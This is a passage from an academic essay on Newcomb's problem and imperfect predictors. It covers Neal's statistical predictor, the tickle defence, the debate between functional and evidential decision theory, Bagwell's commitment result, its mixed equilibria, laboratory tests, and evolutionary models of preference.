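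None of this affects whether the commitment binds. If a member of the second group became a one-boxer the night before, he would still be in that group, so the predictor would still leave his box empty. Her *sensitivity* to an agent is the amount by which q1 exceeds q0 when everything else about the agent stays fixed. Here it is zero for everybody, although she is right 80 percent of the time. An EDT agent that does not know its group will still leave the thousand dollars, but it gained nothing by becoming that sort of agent.

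A choice can also give no news about the prediction when the predictor is highly sensitive. Neal imagines participants who all let a random device decide. Half of them set it to pick one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. She predicts one box for the first group and two for the second, so she too is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who has set his device to 0.8 already knows that box B is full, whatever the device then picks. But her prediction depends on the setting, so if he had set it to 0.2 before she examined him, he would have lost the million.

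### A predictor that someone could build

Several philosophers have doubted that real people face Newcomb's problem. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, wrote of a version with a 90 percent accurate predictor that it "never has faced and never will face any real person". José Luis Bermúdez examined the real situations that others had proposed as examples, rejected all of them, and challenged his opponents to describe one fully, including how a rational person could come to treat his own choice as good evidence of the prediction. *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (Slezak 2013) reports that even Richard Jeffrey, the founder of EDT, stopped accepting Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems and compared them to Escher's staircase, a drawing of an impossible object in which no single part looks wrong.

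Neal answers Ahmed and Bermúdez with a predictor who needs only statistics about people. She sorts participants into categories. For each category, let w be its share of the population, t the fraction of its members who would take one box, and f the chance with which she fills box B for a member. Adding up over all the categories gives her accuracy:

for one-boxers: Σ w t f / Σ w t

for two-boxers: Σ w (1 − t)(1 − f) / Σ w (1 − t)

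The usual statement of Newcomb's problem makes these two figures equal, so she chooses values of f that achieve this.

In one example, 80 percent of the population belongs to a category in which 5 percent take one box, and the other 20 percent belongs to a category in which 55 percent do. If the predictor simply goes with the majority in each category, she is right about 73.3 percent of one-boxers and 89.4 percent of two-boxers. To make the figures equal, she always fills the box for the second category and also fills it for a random 13.9 percent of the first. She is then right about 77 percent of both. (Equality is not free: the gap between the rates at which one-boxers and two-boxers find the million drops from about 0.63 to 0.54.)

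In a second example, a tenth of the population belongs to a category in which 40 percent take one box, and everyone outside it takes both. The highest accuracy the predictor can achieve for one-boxers and two-boxers alike is about 94 percent. To reach it, she fills the box for about 94 percent of the category, even though most of its members take both boxes.

The predictor can't reliably measure t by asking people a hypothetical question, because their answers may not match what they do when the money is real. Instead, she tells a sample of people that they are facing a real predictor with accuracy R, and supports this with false evidence, such as bribed witnesses who claim that she predicted them correctly. She then observes their choices and checks whether the fractions she finds would let her achieve R. If not, she starts again with new people and a lower R, because people may choose differently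 when they think she is less accurate. Once she can achieve the accuracy she announces, later participants will have true evidence of it. Neal admits that possibly no value of R above 0.5005 would pass this test, but he thinks this is unlikely.

The categories can be based on ordinary attributes. Place of birth, height, brain volume and whether someone has taken a philosophy course, each divided in two, give 16 categories. Twenty such attributes would give more than a million, and counting the one-boxers in each would take hundreds of millions of participants. A statistical model that lets the attributes interact only in pairs would need a little over 200 parameters. The predictor could use the model's estimates to sort people into a few bands and then measure t afresh in each band, so that mistakes in the model would not distort her figures.

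An experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky (1992), which Neal reviews, gives some reason to think that useful categories exist. They falsely told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choices from their answers to several dozen earlier questions, and 65 percent then took one box. In retrospect, a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly classified 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. The rule would probably be less accurate on other people, since Shafir and Tversky picked it to fit these 40. Also, with only about a dollar at stake, few of them can have thought hard.

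### What a participant knows about himself

Besides the right overall accuracy, Neal requires that nothing a participant knows while deliberating should change the probability that the prediction is correct, given his choice. This independence condition is harder to meet, and if it fails, the participant cannot simply apply R to himself.

Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019) in which the condition fails. Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant says yes, takes both boxes and finds box B empty. She was still right to take the thousand, because she knew that nearly all her fellow students favour taking both boxes and could infer that box B was empty. If she had instead just arrived from a career in military intelligence and not heard what her classmates think, her choice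 might be evidence of theirs. But she might also think herself too unusual a student for Cassandra's 99 percent accuracy to apply to her.

A participant who does not know his category satisfies the condition exactly. He plausibly would not know it if the predictor used gene variants or brain volume. Someone who knows his category may still satisfy the condition if he has no idea how its members choose, which seems common. Robert Stalnaker, whom Neal quotes, at first assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, for example.

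How closely the predictor's overall accuracy applies to a participant then depends on the size of his category. Neal considers a case with two categories, where the predictor is right 70 percent of the time and the participant initially regards every value of t as equally likely. If the categories are the same size, the participant should give the prediction a 0.7 probability of being correct, whichever choice he makes. If one category contains 80 percent of the population, the probability is 0.717 for its members and 0.631 for everyone else.

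Private knowledge has a similar effect. A participant might have read Nozick's paper, or have developed a headache while thinking about the boxes, and the predictor will not know about the headache. Suppose only a fifth of participants share his private characteristic, and he has no idea how it affects people's choices. His probability that the prediction is correct then falls to about 0.56, because an unusual member's choice is weaker evidence of how the whole category behaves. That is still well above 0.5005, but at that probability an EDT agent would have no reason to forgo a visible prize worth more than about 12 percent of the hidden one.

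The independence condition is stricter than EDT requires. In the most lopsided of Neal's examples, the participant belongs to the smaller category and starts out thinking that people in both categories probably tend to take both boxes. He should give the prediction a 0.769 probability of being correct if he takes one box, but only 0.287 if he takes both, so the condition fails. Yet box B is full with probability 0.769 if he takes one box and 0.713 if he takes both. EDT still recommends taking one box, because the difference of 0.056 is far above the threshold of 0.001.

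The construction only partly answers Ahmed. Neal grants that practical, ethical and financial obstacles will probably prevent anyone from carrying it out, so Ahmed may still be right that no real person will face the problem, but Ahmed is wrong to call it science fiction. The construction answers Bermúdez more fully, because the calculations show where the participant's probabilities come from. Its weak point is private knowledge, since real people know a vast amount about themselves and the exact results hold only when nothing they know makes one category look different from another. Neal suggests that the predictor could keep her categories secret or make them very narrow, but he treats whether this would be enough as an open empirical question.

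### Taking both boxes anyway

Neal describes this predictor to argue that people should take both boxes when they face her, though he gives different advice for a predictor who simulates the participant's thoughts. He begins with a simpler case, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. Suppose the participants are adults in Toronto who know that either 80 percent or 20 percent of Torontonians take one box. The predictor knows which, and fills every box if one-boxers are the majority and none otherwise. By the same calculation as for the two groups, a participant with no other information has a 0.8 probability of choosing as the majority does, so EDT recommends taking one box.

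In Toronto, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers whether the boxes are full or empty, so one-boxers cannot ask them the question they often ask, "If you're so smart, why aren't you rich?" If the boxes are full, two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and one-boxers with $1,000,000. If the boxes are empty, two-boxers leave with $1,000 and one-boxers with nothing. A one-boxer expects to be rich because he takes his own choice as a sign of what most people do, but he would be $1,000 richer if he had taken both boxes.

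With several categories, one-boxers are richer on average, but Neal thinks the reasoning is the same. A participant may not know whether the prediction depended on his ancestry, his reading or his bowling scores. If he learned exactly how any of these connected his choice to the prediction, he would see that he should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, he should take both even if he doesn't know which connection exists.

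The philosopher John Pollock gave a similar argument about a predictor who relies on a gene. He claimed that everyone would agree the participant should take both boxes after being tested for the gene, so paying $500 for the test would be pointless. Ahmed replies that the participant faces different problems before and after the test. His choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test, so there is nothing wrong with choosing differently afterwards. Insisting that this change matters only if he also learns something about what his choice causes would assume that EDT is false.

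In a parallel case about smoking, Neal suggests that an EDT agent would pay for a test and then do the same thing whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. But in the two-group example, an EDT agent would refuse even a free test. It expects $800,000 if it stays ignorant and takes one box, but only $501,000 if it learns its group, because it will then take both boxes (assuming that taking the test is not itself evidence of its group). Ahmed's reply makes this refusal consistent, but avoiding free information about the thing the agent is trying to decide is still odd.

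### The tickle defence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) can sometimes avoid awkward advice if we consider what an agent knows about its own mind. Suppose a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Ellery Eells and others argue that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices this want, or "tickle", already has evidence of the lesion, and choosing to smoke adds no more. The tickle screens off the choice from the lesion, so EDT can recommend smoking.

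A predictor who reads early signs of a decision has the same weakness. If she detects each person's first inclination, and 90 percent of people follow theirs, she is right 90 percent of the time. But an agent that notices it is inclined to take one box can infer that box B is full, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes. Ahmed speculated that Shafir and Tversky's participants thought the MIT program worked this way, which would mean they did not face a genuine Newcomb problem. Neal sees little reason to believe they thought so.

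The defence works only if the common cause acts through beliefs and desires that the agent can notice. Neal imagines a lesion that instead affects how people decide. Everyone wants to smoke and knows the medical facts, but only people with the lesion tend to reason as CDT recommends. The agent then has no tickle to notice before deciding, and EDT again seems to advise against smoking. Eells ruled this out by assuming that rational agents all use the same decision rule. Neal replies that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, and some of them must be mistaken. Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of its link with cancer, so it must work through desire. Neal answers by stipulating that everybody has heard of the link.

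The participants in Newcomb's problem all want the money and have the same information about the boxes, so differences in how they reason are an obvious basis for prediction. The tickle defence therefore seems weaker there than in the smoking case, but it still has some force because an agent may know how it reasons. If an agent knows that it follows EDT and that the predictor fills the box for everyone who does, then it knows which group it belongs to and what that group tends to do. If all such agents noticed this, they would start taking both boxes and the predictor's statistics would change, so the situation could not last.

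### Models and mere correlates

Functional decision theory counts only one kind of connection between an agent and a prediction, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) calls *subjunctive dependence*. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, which are connected in this way because they compute the same function.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argues that most ways of predicting people do not work this way. The predictor might know only a person's nationality and rely on a tendency for Scots to take one box and the English to take both. Or she might have painted box A in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will struggle to leave it. Functional decision theory would treat such connections as mere correlations and recommend taking both boxes. Yet the appeal of taking one box was supposed to be a main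 reason for adopting the theory, and that appeal never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

MacAskill also thinks that functional decision theory has to draw a sharp line where none exists. Suppose some physical process S makes people take one box and also causes money to appear in box B. The theory recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose S affects the box through another person, who looks at S and puts the money in if it indicates a one-boxer. MacAskill expects defenders of the theory to recommend one box here, because somebody is now making a prediction, although S plays the same role as before. One could also make S itself gradually more like a predictor, and at some point a tiny change in its physical structure would change the theory's recommendation.

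In *The omnizoid heighn FDT debate 5*, a blogger called Heighn argues that the go-between makes no difference, because someone who looks only at the lesion is not modelling the agent's decision procedure, so there is still no subjunctive dependence. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* instead accepts that the advice switches. It proposes that an agent look for a mapping between its own decisions and the prediction that it can use to its advantage. There is no such mapping with a predictor who goes by nationality, so the agent should take both boxes, and a Scot who takes only one is crediting the predictor with more insight than she has. A perceptive human judge's prediction is connected to the agent's decision, but usually too crudely to justify leaving box A. With a full simulator, the agent should take one box. The advice switches back for an agent clever enough to tell whether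 it is inside the simulation, which should take one box there and both in reality.

A sharp switch is less troubling if the connection comes in degrees. Suppose a predictor usually predicts from the agent's nationality but, with probability m, consults a model of the agent that is right 99 percent of the time. Her sensitivity is then 0.98m, and taking one box becomes the better policy when m passes about 0.00102. At m = 0.001, just below that threshold, a one-boxer gives up $1,000 and gains $980 on average from the model, so the two policies differ by only $20. EDT's advice also switches when a predictor's accuracy crosses 0.5005, and people don't generally treat that as an objection to EDT.

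This reply assumes that there is a fact about how far a prediction depends on the agent, which is hard to establish while the theory relies on impossible suppositions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares do not instead suppose that the agent is the kind of agent who chooses a given option. This more ordinary supposition seems to be enough for judging predictors. If a particular Scot were a two-boxer, he would still be a Scot, and the predictor would still fill his box. If Parfit's hitchhiker were a man who would pay, his voice would not suggest that he was lying.

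The driver in that story also reads a correlate instead of modelling anyone's reasoning, but her correlate depends on the traveller's disposition. So whether a predictor uses a model or a correlate matters less than whether the correlate would be different if the agent were disposed to act differently. It also matters whether the agent can change the correlate without changing its disposition. If the predictor judges nationality by accent, an Englishman can fake a Scottish accent, collect the million and still take both boxes.

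### What a record can show

Even when a predictor's accuracy does apply to the agent, someone has to establish what it is. How long a record this takes depends on how far the accuracy lies above the threshold. If she were guessing at random, the proportion of correct answers in n independent predictions would have a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. To rule out guessing at the usual 95 percent level, with a one-sided test, her score must exceed 0.5 by 1.645 standard deviations. For a score of 0.5005, this means

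1.645 × 0.5/√n = 0.0005

which gives n of about 2.7 million. Even then, a predictor whose true accuracy was exactly 0.5005 would fail the test half the time. Giving her an 80 percent chance of passing would take about 6.2 million predictions. The tiny accuracy that is enough for Newcomb's prizes is therefore almost impossible to verify, and an agent can be confident of it only if the predictor is in fact a good deal better. A score of 60 percent is distinguishable from guessing after 68 predictions.

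The more of the benefit an agent must give up to keep a commitment, the more accurate the predictor must be, and it can take many predictions to show that a predictor is accurate enough. A hitchhiker who must hand over half the benefit of the ride needs a driver who is right more than two thirds of the time. If the driver scores 70 percent, it takes about 540 predictions to show that her accuracy exceeds two thirds.

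If the predictor's true error rate is e, the chance of n correct predictions in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once e exceeds roughly 3/n. So after 100 correct predictions in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 3 percent. It takes about 300 in a row to support a claim of 99 percent accuracy, and about 30,000 to support one of 99.99 percent.

These figures have to hold separately for people who keep the commitment and people who break it. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whom Neal cites, observed that a predictor can be right nearly all the time without being accurate about both groups. If 297 out of 300 participants take both boxes, a predictor who leaves every box empty is right 99 percent of the time without any skill. For the hitchhiker, the driver's record with promise-breakers is what matters. Suppose a driver picks up 90 percent of honest travellers and has left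 behind all ten promise-breakers she has met. Her true q0 could still be about 0.26, so the record supports a price of only about 71 percent of the benefit. If she had met 30 promise-breakers and left them all behind, it would support about 89 percent.

The predictor who looks only at groups could pass all these tests. Comparing one-boxers with two-boxers inside each group would expose her, but only if the investigator knew which groups to compare. A randomised experiment works without that knowledge. Before the predictor examines anyone, the investigator picks half the participants at random and privately promises them an extra $2,000 for taking one box, enough to make that the better choice. The predictor will fill more boxes for this half if she responds to what people are disposed to do, but about as many for each half if she looks only at groups. Showing a difference of ten percentage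 points takes about 135 people in each half. The result is still an average, though, so a predictor who reads most people well may be unable to read the particular agent deciding whether to keep its word.

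## Checking that the predictor will act on its reading

An accurate predictor gives an agent a reason to keep its word only if she acts on her reading of it. She has her own stakes, and she may do better to turn away agents that look honest or to trust agents that look dishonest. For the predictor's decision, let q1 be the chance that an agent gives a good *reading* if it would keep its word, and q0 the chance that it gives one if it would not. These equal the agent's chances of being trusted only if the predictor trusts every agent with a good reading and no others.

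### The predictor's own threshold

Let b be the base rate, the share of keepers among the agents she might meet. She gains V by trusting a keeper, loses L by trusting a breaker, and gets nothing if she declines. Keepers with good readings make up b·q1 of all the agents she meets, and breakers with good readings make up (1 − b)·q0. Trusting an agent with a good reading pays when

b·q1·V > (1 − b)·q0·L

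Suppose that a tenth of agents are keepers, and that the predictor reads both keepers and breakers correctly 90 percent of the time. Of 1,000 agents, 100 are keepers, and 90 of them get a good reading. So do 90 of the 900 breakers. An agent with a good reading is therefore only as likely to keep its word as to break it. If the predictor would lose more from a broken promise than she would gain from a kept one, she should turn everyone away. An honest agent then gains nothing from its honesty. If she acted on her readings, keepers would be accepted at a rate of 0.9 and breakers at 0.1, and honesty would be worthwhile for an agent even if keeping its word took up to eight ninths of the benefit.

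There is a second threshold, above which she should trust even agents with bad readings:

b·(1 − q1)·V > (1 − b)·(1 − q0)·L

The reading affects the predictor's decision only when the base rate lies between the two thresholds. The table gives this range for three predictors, each 90 percent accurate. The driver earns $1,000 for a ride that costs her $100 in fuel and time, and the lender risks $1,000 to earn $50 in interest.

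| Predictor | Gain from a keeper | Loss from a breaker | Trusts nobody below | Trusts everybody above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | $900 | $100 | 1.2% keepers | 50% keepers |
| Equal stakes | 1 | 1 | 10% keepers | 90% keepers |
| Lender | $50 | $1,000 | 69% keepers | 99.4% keepers |

The driver risks little by stopping, so she stops for a traveller who looks honest even if only one traveller in fifty is. The borrower has a reason to repay only if the lender's readings are correct about 89 percent of the time, and she is just accurate enough. But she will not lend to a borrower who looks honest unless more than two thirds of borrowers are already honest.

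When keepers are rare, the predictor's reading has to be extremely accurate. One estimate is that only one creature in ten billion is honourable enough to keep a certain promise. If that is right, a predictor with equal stakes would need a favourable reading to be about ten billion times as likely for a keeper as for a breaker.

### Selecting keepers and creating them

A predictor can use a reading to pick out agents that are already keepers, and this can give other agents a reason to become keepers. These two effects don't always occur together.

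The predictor needs only favourable odds to select keepers. It does not matter to her whether an agent's reading would have changed if the agent had been different. A predictor who looks only at which of two groups a person belongs to can choose her partners well, even though no member of either group could improve his chances of being chosen by becoming honest. Most of the difficulties about screening off and sensitivity therefore do not affect whether her record is good enough for *her* purposes.

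An agent has a reason to change only if the reading responds to the change and the predictor acts on the reading. An individual agent cannot affect the second condition. If 5 percent of agents are honest and the stakes are equal, a traveller who reforms will probably give a good reading, but the predictor will still assume that he is one of the many breakers she has misread.

If agents respond to the incentive to keep their word, the share who keep it rises. With equal stakes and 90 percent accuracy, once that share exceeds 90 percent, the predictor should trust an agent even when she predicts that it will break its word. An agent can then break its word without losing her trust.

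### Bagwell's result

Economists came to this problem by studying competition between firms. In a model that goes back to Heinrich von Stackelberg, one firm sets its output before its rival does. By committing to a large output, it can induce the rival to produce less. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first firm loses this advantage if the rival observes its choice with even a slight error.

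His result concerns Nash equilibria in which nobody randomises. In a Nash equilibrium, no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. To apply his reasoning to promises, suppose that every agent keeps its word and the predictor knows this. She puts any bad reading down to error and trusts everyone. An agent that breaks its word is then trusted just as often and avoids the burden of keeping it, so it is not an equilibrium for every agent to keep its word. If every agent breaks its word and she knows this, she dismisses good readings as errors and trusts nobody. No agent can gain by keeping its word, so this is an equilibrium.

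The argument works as well at 99.99 percent accuracy as at 90. The agent's own threshold doesn't help, because it assumes that the predictor will respond to what she sees.

The kind of mistake the predictor makes does matter, though. If keepers never give bad readings, she cannot explain a bad reading as a mistake about a keeper. She can reasonably refuse anyone who gives one, and universal keeping can then be an equilibrium even if she sometimes mistakes breakers for keepers. Her mistakes about breakers did more to weaken the agent's incentive to be honest, but Bagwell's argument depends on her mistakes about keepers, which let her dismiss a bad reading as an error.

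Bagwell's argument also depends on the predictor being certain what the agents will do. Suppose that slightly more than 10 percent of agents are incorrigible and would break their word whatever the consequences. With equal stakes and 90 percent accuracy, a bad reading then comes more often from a breaker than from a keeper, even if everyone else is honest. The predictor therefore acts on her readings, and everyone who can choose has good reason to be honest. At 99 percent accuracy, slightly more than 1 percent is enough. Real populations usually include some such people, so a predictor will rarely be as certain as the argument requires.

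### The mixed equilibrium

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out mixed equilibria, in which people randomise. They showed that the game he analysed always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the error is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with any number of players and small errors, rational players can still come close to at least one of the outcomes they could reach with perfect observation, except in games whose payoffs coincide in special ways.

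For example, suppose the agent gains B = 10 from being trusted and gives up c = 1 by keeping its promise when trusted. Suppose also that the predictor's stakes are equal (V = L). The chances of a good reading are again 0.9 for keepers and 0.1 for breakers.

The predictor will sometimes trust and sometimes refuse agents with bad readings only if both options are equally good for her. That requires half of the bad readings to come from keepers and half from breakers, which happens when 90 percent of agents are keepers. Of 1,000 agents, 900 are then keepers and 100 are breakers, and 90 agents in each group give bad readings. She trusts everyone with a good reading.

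Agents, for their part, will be divided between keeping and breaking only if neither is better for them. Let x be the chance that the predictor trusts an agent with a bad reading. A keeper is trusted with probability 0.9 + 0.1x and ends up with 9, while a breaker is trusted with probability 0.1 + 0.9x and ends up with 10. The two do equally well when

9(0.9 + 0.1x) = 10(0.1 + 0.9x)

which gives x of about 0.88. The predictor overlooks most bad readings, but not quite all of them. Keepers are trusted nearly 99 percent of the time and breakers nearly 89 percent, and both average about 8.9. This is close to the 9 that an agent would get if everyone could see that it was honest. At 99 percent accuracy, 99 percent of agents keep their word, and the predictor trusts about 90 percent of those with bad readings.

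So honesty can be widespread even with a fallible predictor, but in this equilibrium the commitment does not quite bind, because keepers do exactly as well as breakers and have no positive reason to keep their word. An incentive appears only when the share of keepers moves away from 90 percent. If the share falls, the predictor stops trusting agents with bad readings, and keepers do better than breakers. If it rises, she trusts everyone, and breakers do better.

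The predictor gains nothing by looking at the readings, because she would earn 0.8V per agent whether she trusted everybody or only agents with good readings. If she could bind herself to refuse everyone with a bad reading, every agent would have a reason to be honest, and she would earn 0.9V. Binding herself to trust slightly fewer than 88 percent of agents with bad readings would also keep everyone honest, and would earn her almost 0.99V. But once everyone was honest, she would always do better to trust the next agent with a bad reading, so she needs a commitment of her own.

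*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) showed that in many standard games, including the usual models of firms competing on quantity or price, a small cost of observation leaves both sides with the same payoffs as if observation were impossible. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. The promise with only two possible acts is less sensitive to this cost. If reading an agent costs the predictor 0.05V, there is an equilibrium in which 85 percent of agents keep their word. She reads about one agent in eight, acts on what she finds, and trusts the rest. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) likewise found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment when the second party can pay for a more or less precise signal.

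### Which equilibrium to expect

The equilibrium with no trust still exists alongside the mixed one. If the predictor refuses everyone, an agent gains nothing by being honest, and if hardly anyone is honest, the predictor is right to refuse. More accurate readings don't remove this equilibrium as long as some error remains.

Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria that selects the one close to full commitment. Evolutionary models give weaker support for commitment. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, by Oechssler and Schlag, compares several processes by which a population might learn or evolve. Only one, in which people continuously move towards their best response to what others are doing, always led to the commitment outcome. The others could also end with no commitment, and in Schlag and Oechssler's *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*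 many of them led only to no commitment.

Their results concern Bagwell's example. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives its payoffs. The first party gets 5 if it commits and the second party gives way, and 3 if it commits and the second party does not. Without commitment, those payoffs are 6 and 4. Committing therefore always lowers the first party's payoff by 1, half of the 2 it gains when the second party gives way. Turocy computed the equilibria at each level of accuracy and found one with a high rate of commitment only if the signal was at least 75 percent accurate. (It also exists at 25 percent or below, where the second party can read the signal backwards.) An agent needs the same 75 percent accuracy in a Newcomb problem whose visible prize is half the hidden one. A predictor who falls short of the agent's threshold cannot support the mixed equilibrium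 either.

A hitchhiker may find it easier to escape the equilibrium in which drivers trust nobody, because he pays only if he gets the ride. When drivers stop for nobody, an honest traveller does no worse than a dishonest one, so the share of honest travellers could rise by chance. In the example with equal stakes, once that share passed 10 percent, drivers would start to act on good readings and honest travellers would do better than dishonest ones. If becoming honest had a drawback of its own, honest travellers would do worse than the others until their share had somehow reached that level.

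### A laboratory test

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game has the same structure as his example. The leader chooses whether to commit, and the follower chooses whether to give way. The payoffs below are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower gives way | Follower resists |
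|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader does not commit | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower wants to give way to a committed leader and resist one who isn't committed. Huck and Müller assigned 40 economics students to each of three versions, in which the follower learned the leader's choice with 100, 99 or 90 percent accuracy. The instructions described the choices only as left and right. Half the students in each version were leaders throughout. Each student played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the versions with errors, the leader stuck a note of the choice inside an open envelope and drew a numbered chip from an urn of 100. Depending on the number, the experimenters wrote either the true choice or the false one on the outside, then sealed the envelope. The follower answered before opening it. Another 22 students played ten rounds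 at 90 percent accuracy.

When there are errors, no leaders commit in Bagwell's equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium close to full commitment, 99 percent commit at the higher accuracy and 90 percent at the lower. The table shows how many leaders actually committed.

| Accuracy of the signal | First round | Last round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
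| 99%, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 90%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

In the first round at 90 percent accuracy, most leaders did not commit, which gives Bagwell's prediction some support. But more of them committed as they gained experience, and by the end their behaviour fit his equilibrium badly. Oddly, leaders committed more often at 99 percent accuracy than at 100 percent. Huck and Müller suspect that students in the version without errors understood the game by the second round and then got bored, while the envelopes kept the others interested.

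Committing earned leaders more because followers mostly responded to the signal as if it were true. When it indicated commitment, they resisted in fewer than 8 percent of cases. If followers always treated the signal as true and it was 90 percent accurate, a leader would earn an average of 4.48 marks by committing and 3.52 by not committing.

Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players might have reached the mixed equilibrium. Their tests on leaders in the last round could not rule this out, but the tests were weak, since 11 leaders are too few to distinguish a rate of 90 percent from one of 80. The followers fit the equilibrium less well. At 90 percent accuracy, the equilibrium rate of giving way when the signal indicates no commitment is 37.5 percent, but followers did so in only 10 of 84 cases, or about 12 percent, over all rounds of the two sessions at that accuracy. The leaders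 don't seem to have been randomising either, since the same two students account for every refusal to commit in the last three rounds of the longer session. A simpler explanation is that followers believed what they were told and leaders learned to rely on this.

Müller (1999) reports in *The quality of the signal matters* that the results were due to the quality of the signal, not to followers giving way merely because they knew the leader had moved first.

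These results are encouraging for anyone who must rely on an ordinary human predictor, since people seem to act on readings that a perfectly rational observer might dismiss. But the students knew exactly how accurate the signal was, and they could lose at most a few marks for a mistake. An experienced predictor who had met almost only honest agents might well learn to ignore bad readings, and the experiment gave followers little chance to learn this.

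### When preferences are only sometimes visible

Evolution is one possible source of the base rate. *Evolution of Preferences* (Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, 2007) models a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Each player acts on its own preferences, which may differ from the material payoffs that determine how fast its type spreads. With probability p, a player sees the other's preferences exactly, and otherwise it learns nothing about them.

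They prove that if preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players could not all get higher material payoffs by playing differently. If preferences are never visible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in the material payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching, is stable. For outcomes in which nobody randomises, these conclusions mostly still hold when p is close to 1 or 0, except that an inefficient strict equilibrium can become unstable as soon as p is above zero.

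The prisoner's dilemma shows how this can happen. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and that everyone defects. A few newcomers then arrive who cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer. If two newcomers meet and each has just a 1 percent chance of recognising the other, each gains an average of 0.03 from the other's cooperation and loses 0.01 from its own, for a net gain of 0.02. In all other meetings, newcomers do as well as everyone else. They therefore have a small advantage from the start, so universal defection is not stable.

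More generally, the literature reviewed in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2019) suggests that evolution favours purely self-interested preferences only if preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. When everyone's preferences are visible, evolution destabilises pure self-interest in virtually all games. If rare types meet each other unusually often, perhaps because relatives live close together, evolution favours preferences that include some concern for doing what would be best if everyone did it.

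In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, a player rarely sees the other's preferences, but what the player does see is always accurate. By contrast, Pardo's *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (2017) shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, no matter how often players receive it.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, even rare mistakes change the result. Suppose newcomers still recognise one another 1 percent of the time, but also mistake an ordinary defector for a newcomer once in a thousand meetings. When they first arrive, nearly everyone they meet is a defector, so they lose more from these mistakes than they gain from recognising one another. They do better than defectors only once they make up more than about 5.6 percent of the population.

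## Whether a near-perfect predictor is possible

The predictors in the standard stories are right at least 99 percent of the time, sometimes about a person they have just met. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that nobody could predict people that well, but most of their arguments rule out less than they seem to.

### Whether the assumptions are consistent

Newcomb's problem needs a highly accurate predictor who gets no information from the future, and a participant who still makes a genuine choice after she has filled the boxes. The philosopher J. L. Mackie claimed in 1977 that no conceivable situation could satisfy the whole of the puzzle's intended specification. Neal reports one of his worries. If a person's earlier character already settles what he will do, Mackie thought it idle to ask what he should do, though he was less strict about predictors who are sometimes wrong.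 Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, uses the name "Wittgensteins" for people who dismiss the puzzle on similar grounds. They say that if the predictor existed, nobody would have free will, so nobody would be choosing anything. (He used to be one of them.)

This is not a strong reason to doubt that the participant chooses freely, and it leaves open whether the predictor could exist. People often predict their friends' decisions correctly, and their friends do not conclude that deliberating is pointless. A person can be predictable because he reliably thinks things through and acts on the result. In any case, the driver in the hitchhiker story only needs to know whether the traveller will pay.

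Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, mention a proof that any prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task, but they say this does not resolve the paradox. The proof rules out only a predictor who could never be wrong about anything, because an algorithm that fails on one task may succeed on every task anyone cares about.

Wolpert and Benford's own solution uses the mathematics of that proof. People who take both boxes assume they can choose independently of the prediction, while people who take one box assume the predictor controls how often her forecast matches each choice. Wolpert and Benford show that these assumptions conflict. Suppose the choice is statistically independent of the prediction, and the predictor predicts two boxes with probability g. She is then right about two-boxers with probability g and about one-boxers with probability 1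 − g. These probabilities add up to 1, so she cannot be right more than half the time about both.

The conflict arises at almost any level of accuracy, which is why Wolpert and Benford call perfect prediction a red herring. Benford knew Newcomb, and they report that he never insisted on a perfect predictor. (He said he would take only box B, because "why fight a God-like being?")

Neal replies that the problem is defined by the predictor having some skill, which she would lack if her predictions were independent of the choices. A prediction can be correlated with a choice without either causing the other. This seems right, and it leaves Wolpert and Benford with the narrower result that nobody can consistently believe both that the predictor is skilled and that, among all the people she examines, choices are unrelated to her predictions.

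### Agents that work out the forecast

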